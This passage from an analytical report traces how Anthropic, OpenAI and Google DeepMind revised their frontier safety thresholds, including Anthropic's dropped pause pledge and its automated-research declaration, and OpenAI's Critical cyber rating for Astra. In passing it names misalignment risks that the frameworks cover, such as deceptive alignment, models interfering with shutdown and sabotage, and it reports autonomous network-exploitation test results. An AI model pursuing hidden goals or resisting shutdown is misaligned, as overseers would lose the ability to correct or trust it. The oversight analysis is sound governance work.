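Any of these measures would need a baseline from before the promise came under pressure. The New York Fed first asked dealers its question about inflation and unemployment a month after the Federal Reserve named a date. Femia and colleagues therefore had to piece together a single earlier data point from answers to other questions. Researchers who begin asking about an AI developer's pause only when a model is close to the threshold will have the same gap.

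## How AI developers' thresholds have been kept, rewritten or dropped

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frontier safety frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024, and had revised them at least twelve times by July 2026. Anthropic kept a demanding commitment in May 2025 by switching on new safeguards when the trigger applied, but dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026. Several revisions that reduced a developer's duties came shortly before a model reached the relevant threshold, or when the developer was struggling to rule out that one had.

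### Anthropic's first thresholds

The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined these two levels in detail but had left ASL-4 and above largely blank until it knew more about such models. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a new level and the safeguards for that level were not ready.

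One of the original triggers was autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running without human help. In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would face more tests, and Anthropic would speed up its work on safeguards, but ASL-3 would no longer follow automatically. In this respect the checkpoint is more like the Bank of England's 7 percent unemployment threshold, which called for a reassessment of interest rates rather than an automatic rise. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had set the original trigger partly to have something in place while it learned more about the danger, and had since decided that abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3.

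Under version 2.0, Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or signal danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The change made it harder for outsiders to use a named test to check whether a model had crossed a threshold. But it also required Anthropic to act when it could not show that a model was safe, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

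At the same time, Anthropic admitted to four lapses under the first version. It finished one round of tests three days late. It changed its autonomy tasks without amending the policy, although the policy arguably required an amendment. It also left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area it did not design its tests to leave the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses posed more than minimal risk, which seems plausible. It responded to three of the four by changing or clarifying the rule.

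### ASL-3 as a precaution

Anthropic first switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. They include classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), access controls for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the restrictions, and tighter security for model weights.

Anthropic took this step as a precaution, without concluding that a model had definitely crossed the threshold. It later described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

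This is the clearest case in the three companies' revision histories of a developer keeping a triggered commitment. Anthropic could have used the uncertainty as a reason to wait, but it acted. The safeguards took a lot of work, but Anthropic found that it could put them in place alone and "at reasonable costs". The episode is therefore weak evidence of what the company would have done if it could have complied only by stopping.

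Anthropic had also eased its obligations twice in the preceding weeks. Version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025, dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company developed models at the level below. ASL-3 models were close, so the tests for ASL-4 would soon have been due. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. The changelog lists the dropped promise, but the short summary on Anthropic's updates page mentions only the new one.

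Version 2.2 followed on 14 May and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders acting for a state. The standard now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's restrictions) than through theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal a model. The argument has some force, but one insider who stole the weights and published them would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

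### The end of the pause commitment

In May 2025 the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language and the promise to pause that it implied.

The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It will also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it does not regard as hard commitments. The more demanding measures are now recommendations to the industry, including security good enough to stop a state from stealing model weights (Security Level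 4 on a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation).

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, its term for models past its threshold for automated AI research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

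The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. On 10 February, the company had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, the level at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. But it said this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective judgment than it would like. If a model did cross the threshold, Anthropic had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The company voluntarily published a report on sabotage risks for Opus 4.6. Two weeks later, Anthropic kept only a higher threshold in version 3.0 and no longer promised the full explanation that crossing AI R&D-4 would have required.

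### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, capability levels were more ambiguous than it had expected, so reaching one did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, the American government had moved slowly on AI safety and was putting more weight on competitiveness. Third, one company might not be able to achieve the safeguards for the higher levels alone. RAND described its top security level as "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community.

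The argument behind these was that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful competitors could set the pace. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It had considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but rejected the idea as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic also considers the old policy a success in some respects. Its staff built better classifiers because they had to comply with ASL-3, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and the ideas informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic kept these benefits when it withdrew the promise, which resembles time inconsistency but does not show that the company planned it.

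### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The fullest assessment of the change is *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Williams and Freund, who give their own views in the post, report that many people had understood the pause commitment as binding and that some lost trust in Anthropic when it dropped the commitment. Critics complained that Anthropic had let people think the promise was firmer than it was and never corrected them.

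Anthropic's defenders can point to an escape clause that was always in the policy. In the first version, it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 made the clause much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund note that the broader clause made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle.

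The critics are right about how the policy read, since Anthropic put the commitment in the opening sentence and the exception in a footnote. But Anthropic withdrew the promise before reaching a point at which the policy required it to pause, so it did not break the promise, and it had said from the start that it would revise the policy. In terms of the four outcomes, Anthropic abandoned the promise for the case that matters most, in which safeguards are late and rivals are pressing ahead, and replaced it with narrower promises for two easier cases.

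The new policy changes the default, even though the old one already had an escape clause. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and has to do more only if there is strong evidence about its competitors. When that evidence is unclear, as Anthropic expects it often to be, the company can continue where the old policy favoured stopping.

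Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options if it could not put the required safeguards in place.

- It could keep the pause commitment and actually pause, which would mean falling behind.
- It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
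- It could drop the commitment, explain why, and offer other measures.

They prefer the last because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain a commitment it will not follow. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

Another of Anthropic's reported justifications was that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, so removing the penalty should make it more candid. Later events give this some support. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its automated-research threshold. The declaration also had much milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had under a firm duty to pause.

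The argument that withdrawing the pledge was honest is strong if the pledge was empty, but weaker if it would have made a pause even somewhat more likely. Williams and Freund accept that the pledge raised the reputational stakes, because a company that deployed a model without adequate safeguards would have faced scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else. They doubt that a Risk Report that justified deployment despite identifying unacceptable risk would have the same effect. Anthropic probably lost less trust by withdrawing the pledge early than it would have by ignoring it later.

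A fourth option was arguably to keep the pause as the default and make exceptions hard to use. Flood and Isard's model of escape clauses suggests this approach. Anthropic could have required its board to approve each exception and publish the reasons. Version 3.0 has a weaker form of this requirement. If Anthropic relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk, the Risk Report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

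Williams and Freund also worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may now weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency. Another concern is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They argue that it could have promised more unilaterally, such as minimum spending on its safety goals, and that it should be pushing harder for regulation if collective action is the real problem.

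### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic published four smaller updates between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause even where the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight by letting the Trust request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, dated 8 July, reduced internal transparency. Anthropic had promised to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promised to show them to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest. It said it made the change because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive.

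Versions 3.1 and 3.4 also made the automated-research threshold harder to reach by narrowing its definition. In April, Anthropic specified that AI would have to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity. In July, it excluded cases in which AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress no faster than before. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later.

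Version 3.4 was still the newest listed when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. The Roadmap has changed since July. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks on 6 October, almost three months early, and removed that goal from the list.

Outside the policy, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. No security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading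 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic slowed down nine months after dropping its promise to do so, which counts against the view that it would never accept a costly delay. But this delay was much easier to accept than one under the old commitment could have been, because Anthropic chose the timing, set the standard it wanted to meet and will decide when it has met it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", while arguing that developers need to slow down.

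Anthropic announced the delay as criticism from AI safety researchers and advocates was growing, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Concern for its reputation may therefore have influenced the company even without a formal pledge. Its shares rose on the news, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

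OpenAI published its first framework in beta in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025. The second version focuses on three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It no longer covers the risk that models could manipulate people. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead handle this risk through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models for political campaigning and lobbying and watching for violations. These restrictions can reduce harm, but OpenAI is no longer obliged to hold back a model that reaches a given level of ability to manipulate people.

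In May 2026, thirteen months after dropping manipulation from its voluntary policy, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI probably took up manipulation again because of these legal requirements. It described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

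OpenAI also changed its rule for releasing models in April 2025. Fortune reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" one if it had taken suitable steps to reduce the risk. This change was smaller than it sounds, because the earlier limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. The new clause about rivals was a bigger change, because it let OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's release.

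In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented the update as a tightening and promised stronger requirements for sufficiently reducing severe risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison of the two versions on an AI safety forum, called the new one more sensibly structured and said it took much better account of misaligned models inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI had not said how confident it must be that its safeguards work. A company could meet such a requirement with safeguards it merely believes are adequate.

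The second version of OpenAI's framework kept a duty to halt development at the Critical level. In August 2026, shortly after OpenAI had paused some internal work over the cyber capabilities of its forthcoming Astra model, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. The update that OpenAI had expected to make before any model reached the Critical level was therefore still unfinished when Astra was close to it.

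### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times since May 2024, mostly by adding to it. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, the first version set capability thresholds, which DeepMind calls Critical Capability Levels, in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The February 2025 version added deceptive alignment, the risk that a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

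In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, five months after OpenAI had removed manipulation from its own framework. Google DeepMind also expanded its plans for models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Autonomy no longer had its own section. The table of contents for that version lists only misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, so part of the original concern about autonomy had probably moved under the last two headings.

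The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework introduced Tracked Capability Levels, early-warning levels that require the company to assess and reduce a risk once it becomes significant, before a model reaches the critical level. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Anthropic had loosened its standard on insiders a year earlier, although the two companies may mean different kinds of insider.

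Google DeepMind's framework is a less useful test of commitments to halt, because its stated purpose is to prepare mitigation plans in advance for severe risks when a model attains a critical level. Adding a new level requires little of a developer while its models are far below it, so the additions show what the company takes seriously more than what it would give up.

### The timing of the changes

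The table sorts the main changes by outcome. "Weaker" and "stricter" compare the new terms with the old ones.

| Date | Change | Outcome | How close models were |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic turns its autonomy trigger into a checkpoint | Replaced, weaker | Below the level |
| October 2024 | Anthropic replaces fixed tests with an argued case | Replaced, harder to check but wider in scope | Below the level |
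| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Replaced, weaker | About two months before ASL-3 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI removes manipulation | Abandoned as a capability threshold | Unclear |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause about rivals | Replaced, weaker | No model rated Critical |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security | Replaced, weaker | Same month as ASL-3 |
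| May 2025 | Anthropic switches on ASL-3 | Kept | Possibly at the level |
| February 2026 | Anthropic removes its lower automated-research threshold | Replaced, weaker | Increasingly hard to rule out |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its general promise to pause | Abandoned, with narrower promises for two cases | No pause yet required |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds early-warning levels | Replaced, stricter | Unclear |
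| April and July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its higher automated-research threshold | Reinterpreted | Four to seven months before it was declared met |

The developers announced all of these changes. Four of the changes that reduced Anthropic's duties came either within about seven months of when those duties would have mattered or when the company was already unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause at the same time as the lower research threshold.

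Some of this timing has an innocent explanation. A developer learns most about a threshold when its models get close to it, because only then does it have to decide exactly what the words mean and what the safeguards would involve. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England also changed their guidance late, but doing so did not free them from any obligation. Anthropic's changes in March and May 2025 and in February 2026 each reduced what it would, or might, otherwise soon have had to do. Its stated reasons were specific and mostly reasonable, but the people who judged them also stood to benefit from accepting them.

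## Two AI thresholds declared crossed in 2026, and what followed

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each declared that they had reached one of the highest thresholds in their frameworks. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, with some of the model's functions restricted. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that automates AI research. By then its policy required very little of the company, largely because of changes it had made in February.

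### Five wordings of the automated-research threshold

Anthropic added a threshold for research automation in October 2024. It reasoned that models able to speed up AI research could bring on other dangers faster than anyone could assess them. It has reworded the threshold four times since.

| Version | Test | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model can "significantly advance AI development" | Progress could outpace the company's ability to assess new risks |
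| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: a model can "fully automate entry-level AI research work". Upper level: it can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | To separate two levels of ability and specify the safeguards for each |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI packs two years of progress into one; no lower level | Part of the general rewrite |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The pace of progress doubles, not just researchers' productivity | To match the threshold's "underlying intent" |
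| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, not just twice as fast as it would now be without AI | A steady pace gives little reason to expect a runaway one |

Effective scaling combines growth in computing power and in the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The two levels of 2025 were far apart because a model could replace junior researchers yet barely change the overall pace if computing power or good ideas were scarce.

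Anthropic described the April revision as mostly clarification but acknowledged that some changes to this threshold were substantive. The July revision responded to a question raised in discussion by excluding cases in which something such as a chip shortage offsets the speedup from AI. Anthropic reasoned that the two effects might continue to cancel out. It wanted the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better models help to build still better ones at increasing speed, but admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

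The July reasoning makes sense for a threshold meant to detect a feedback loop. But a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research and still stay below the threshold. If the chip shortage then ended, progress could speed up suddenly, leaving little time to prepare.

### What doubled progress means

Anthropic can meet the present threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has three conditions:

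- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- Progress seems likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

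Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an ordinary year in which a developer uses 3 times as much computing power and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubled progress means making two ordinary years' gains in one year. Because gains multiply from year to year, the total is 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

By the same figures, doubling the pace of research may not be enough. If computing power still grows 3-fold in a year and AI doubles the pace at which algorithms improve, algorithms become 9 times as efficient in that year. The total gain is 27-fold, or only a year and a half of ordinary progress. A total gain of 81-fold would require algorithms to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

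Faster researchers also have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that speeding up the staff's work fourfold would make AI progress about 1.75 times faster. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was as good as before, all of Kwa's economic models imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

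### The February and August risk reports

In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR reviewed that part of the report and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. METR thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

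On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public reports that the model had automated a key field.

The next Risk Report, in August, covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a week after the latest rewording of the threshold took effect. Anthropic said it had not met the threshold because AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. According to SiliconANGLE, it added that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, although it did not plan to release its strongest internal model.

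The evidence on this model, which Anthropic called Model 2, was mixed. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on Anthropic's test of whether a model could stand in for its researchers. The released Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. But Model 2 was ahead by only about a month's normal progress on Anthropic's general capability index.

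METR read the unredacted August report, which was less reassuring than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the report implied a factor of 1.97.

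Anthropic's public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough for that difference to be meaningful, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR's evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned against a July crossing.

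### METR's estimate for October

METR published a larger study on the same day. It had worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

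The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The table lists METR's estimates from the index alongside two measures of how fast people work.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2021 to 2024 | 8 times |
| Staff's own estimate of their speedup from the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times |
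| Growth of the index since October 2025 against the earlier trend | 1.9 times |
| The same, under METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The staff's estimate comes from informal polls that METR treated as very loose evidence. The 1.9 figure has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the index alone cannot show whether progress had doubled.

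The baseline also matters. METR noted that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was. To guard against this, Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at twice the rate of progress during the fastest extended period without much help from AI. If progress in that period had been, say, 20 percent faster than METR's baseline, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

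METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress had become twice as fast, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. That would fall short of a test that required AI alone to double the pace, but Anthropic's wording requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern about competitors is reasonable, particularly for information about how to do AI research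 faster, but it means that the public has least access to the evidence on this threshold.

### The announcement in a prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and American companies that do so must file a prospectus that describes the main risks. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant passage:

- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred".
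- On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it said it had determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. It said it had not based this on what it had observed from current models.

In the last version, Anthropic also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The day before, it had said in the system card (the published safety assessment) for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected progress. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, so Anthropic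 seems to have met the threshold through the expected acceleration of progress rather than by having a model that could replace its researchers.

A developer that waits for benchmarks to show faster progress will act late, because the research behind that progress will already have been done. A test based on expectations can avoid this delay, but inaccurate forecasts can also cause one. In 2021, the European Central Bank's inflation forecasts were too low, which delayed its first rate rise. The ECB published those forecasts, so outsiders could see why it was waiting and later see how far off it had been. Anthropic, by contrast, redacted its forecasts for future models, and it does not specify in the prospectus which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

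The announcement was easy to miss. By 12 November Zinner had found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Even close readers of the filings had other things to look at. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covered the 2 November version mainly for its financial figures and mentioned new AI safety text last.

The prospectus probably made Anthropic more careful about what it disclosed, because a company can be liable to investors for a material misstatement or omission in a prospectus, whereas its safety policy is voluntary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the original filing as a business plan built on "closing the loop", in which AI improves AI, and as a claim that Anthropic would lose to its rivals otherwise. On that reading, meeting the threshold was a safety warning but also a sign to investors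 that the business was on track. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described an offering of 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each.

### What Anthropic had to do at the threshold

Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to do at this threshold:

- Complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers.
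- Keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with the published principles for its models.
- Assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings.
- Become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its reward programme together.
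- Report on all of this in its Risk Reports, with review by at least one outside expert.

These goals are demanding, but none requires Anthropic to hold back a model until the goal is met. The much stricter measures for this threshold are only recommendations to the industry.

Two firmer duties depend on whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one past this threshold. If a heavily redacted Risk Report covers such a model, an outside organisation must review the whole report and may publish its findings. Anthropic must also delay development in certain cases that depend on its rivals. But Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming a model that had crossed it, so on a literal reading it might not yet have owed the outside review. The duty to delay can apply earlier, when such a model is imminent, but only if there is clear evidence about rivals.

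Anthropic's most concrete duty is to discuss the threshold in its next Risk Report, due by about mid-February 2027. The company has said it is evaluating what the determination implies and will publish more. The most visible change since the determination is the training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November, but the plan for this threshold did not require it.

### Whether earlier wordings would have been met sooner

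Anthropic would probably have met the entry-level test some months before November, or at least been unable to rule it out. It was already hard to rule out for Opus 4.6 in February, and the next big model, Mythos Preview, was a large improvement. A strict reader of "fully automate" could still have argued that no model did everything a junior researcher does.

A test of researchers' productivity would have been even easier to meet, especially if it relied on their own reports. In November 2025 wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, quoted a complaint that heavy users of Claude at Anthropic were already reporting a median twofold speedup, while the company's tests of AI research were close to saturation. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, which inflates such reports. Kwa's estimate, which does not depend on them, implies that productivity had doubled by the second quarter of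 2026.

The February 2026 wording, which required two years of progress in one year, is harder to apply because the result depends heavily on which two years are counted. It would probably have been met at about the same time as the current version. The July revision seems to have made little difference. It matters only when AI speeds up research but overall progress stays flat, and METR's evidence suggests that overall progress did speed up. Removing the lower level in February mattered far more than either later revision.

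Before Anthropic said so, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have crossed even the present threshold, based on her reading of METR's report and the policy, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR itself does not decide whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined whether AI was already dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic, but said it was not checking compliance with any specific threshold.

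In August, Mowshowitz had predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. Anthropic did neither in November. It declared the threshold met when it could still have defended a finding that it was just below, though by then the declaration had little downside for the company.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

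When OpenAI first warned about Astra in August 2026, the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework was still in force. Before the release, OpenAI explained that a model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity by meeting either of two criteria. At launch, OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

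At this level, the framework required adequate safeguards during the model's development as well as at release. It required OpenAI to halt development only until it had specified those safeguards, which a company can do well before building them.

OpenAI paused some internal work soon after the first evidence. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. It said it had reached that conclusion only the night before, after a few days of internal test results and expert assessments. Like Anthropic when it activated ASL-3, OpenAI treated this uncertainty as reason enough to act.

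OpenAI released Astra 27 days later. The stronger protections included stricter isolation of the model, encryption of its checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and closer monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). At first, ordinary users could use Astra only for defensive security tasks such as code review. OpenAI limited the more advanced functions to a group of testers and planned to extend them to trusted defenders through its Daybreak programme. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* also reported that Astra scored 100 percent on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench and 42.4 percent on another, ExploitGym. Because 100 percent is the maximum, ExploitBench can no longer show whether another model is stronger than Astra.

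OpenAI went on to build new products on GPT-6 Astra. On 29 September, it added an appendix to the model's system card on "dots", agents that run continuously and use Astra, according to the card's change log (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's framework allows such products if the safeguards are adequate, so a Critical rating restricts how OpenAI may offer a model more than whether it may offer one.

On the public evidence, OpenAI kept its commitment. It identified the danger before release, paused some work and added protections. But outsiders cannot confirm that it met the duty to halt, because a partial pause was enough only if OpenAI had already specified the safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI also judged for itself whether the safeguards were adequate.

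### The UK institute's tests

On 1 December, three months after the release, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an outside check in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Both Astra models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

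The conditions favoured the models, because nobody was actively defending the network and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than the institute had intended. A real organisation with staff watching for intruders would probably be harder to attack. But OpenAI's threshold concerns well-protected systems in general and does not require a model to beat active defenders, so the results still support the rating, but less strongly.

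The institute ran the tests with OpenAI's safeguards switched off. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, and it shows roughly what a thief could do with stolen weights. The institute did not test whether the safeguards stop ordinary users from using those abilities, which matters most for the decision to release the model.

### How the two declarations differed

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
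|---|---|---|
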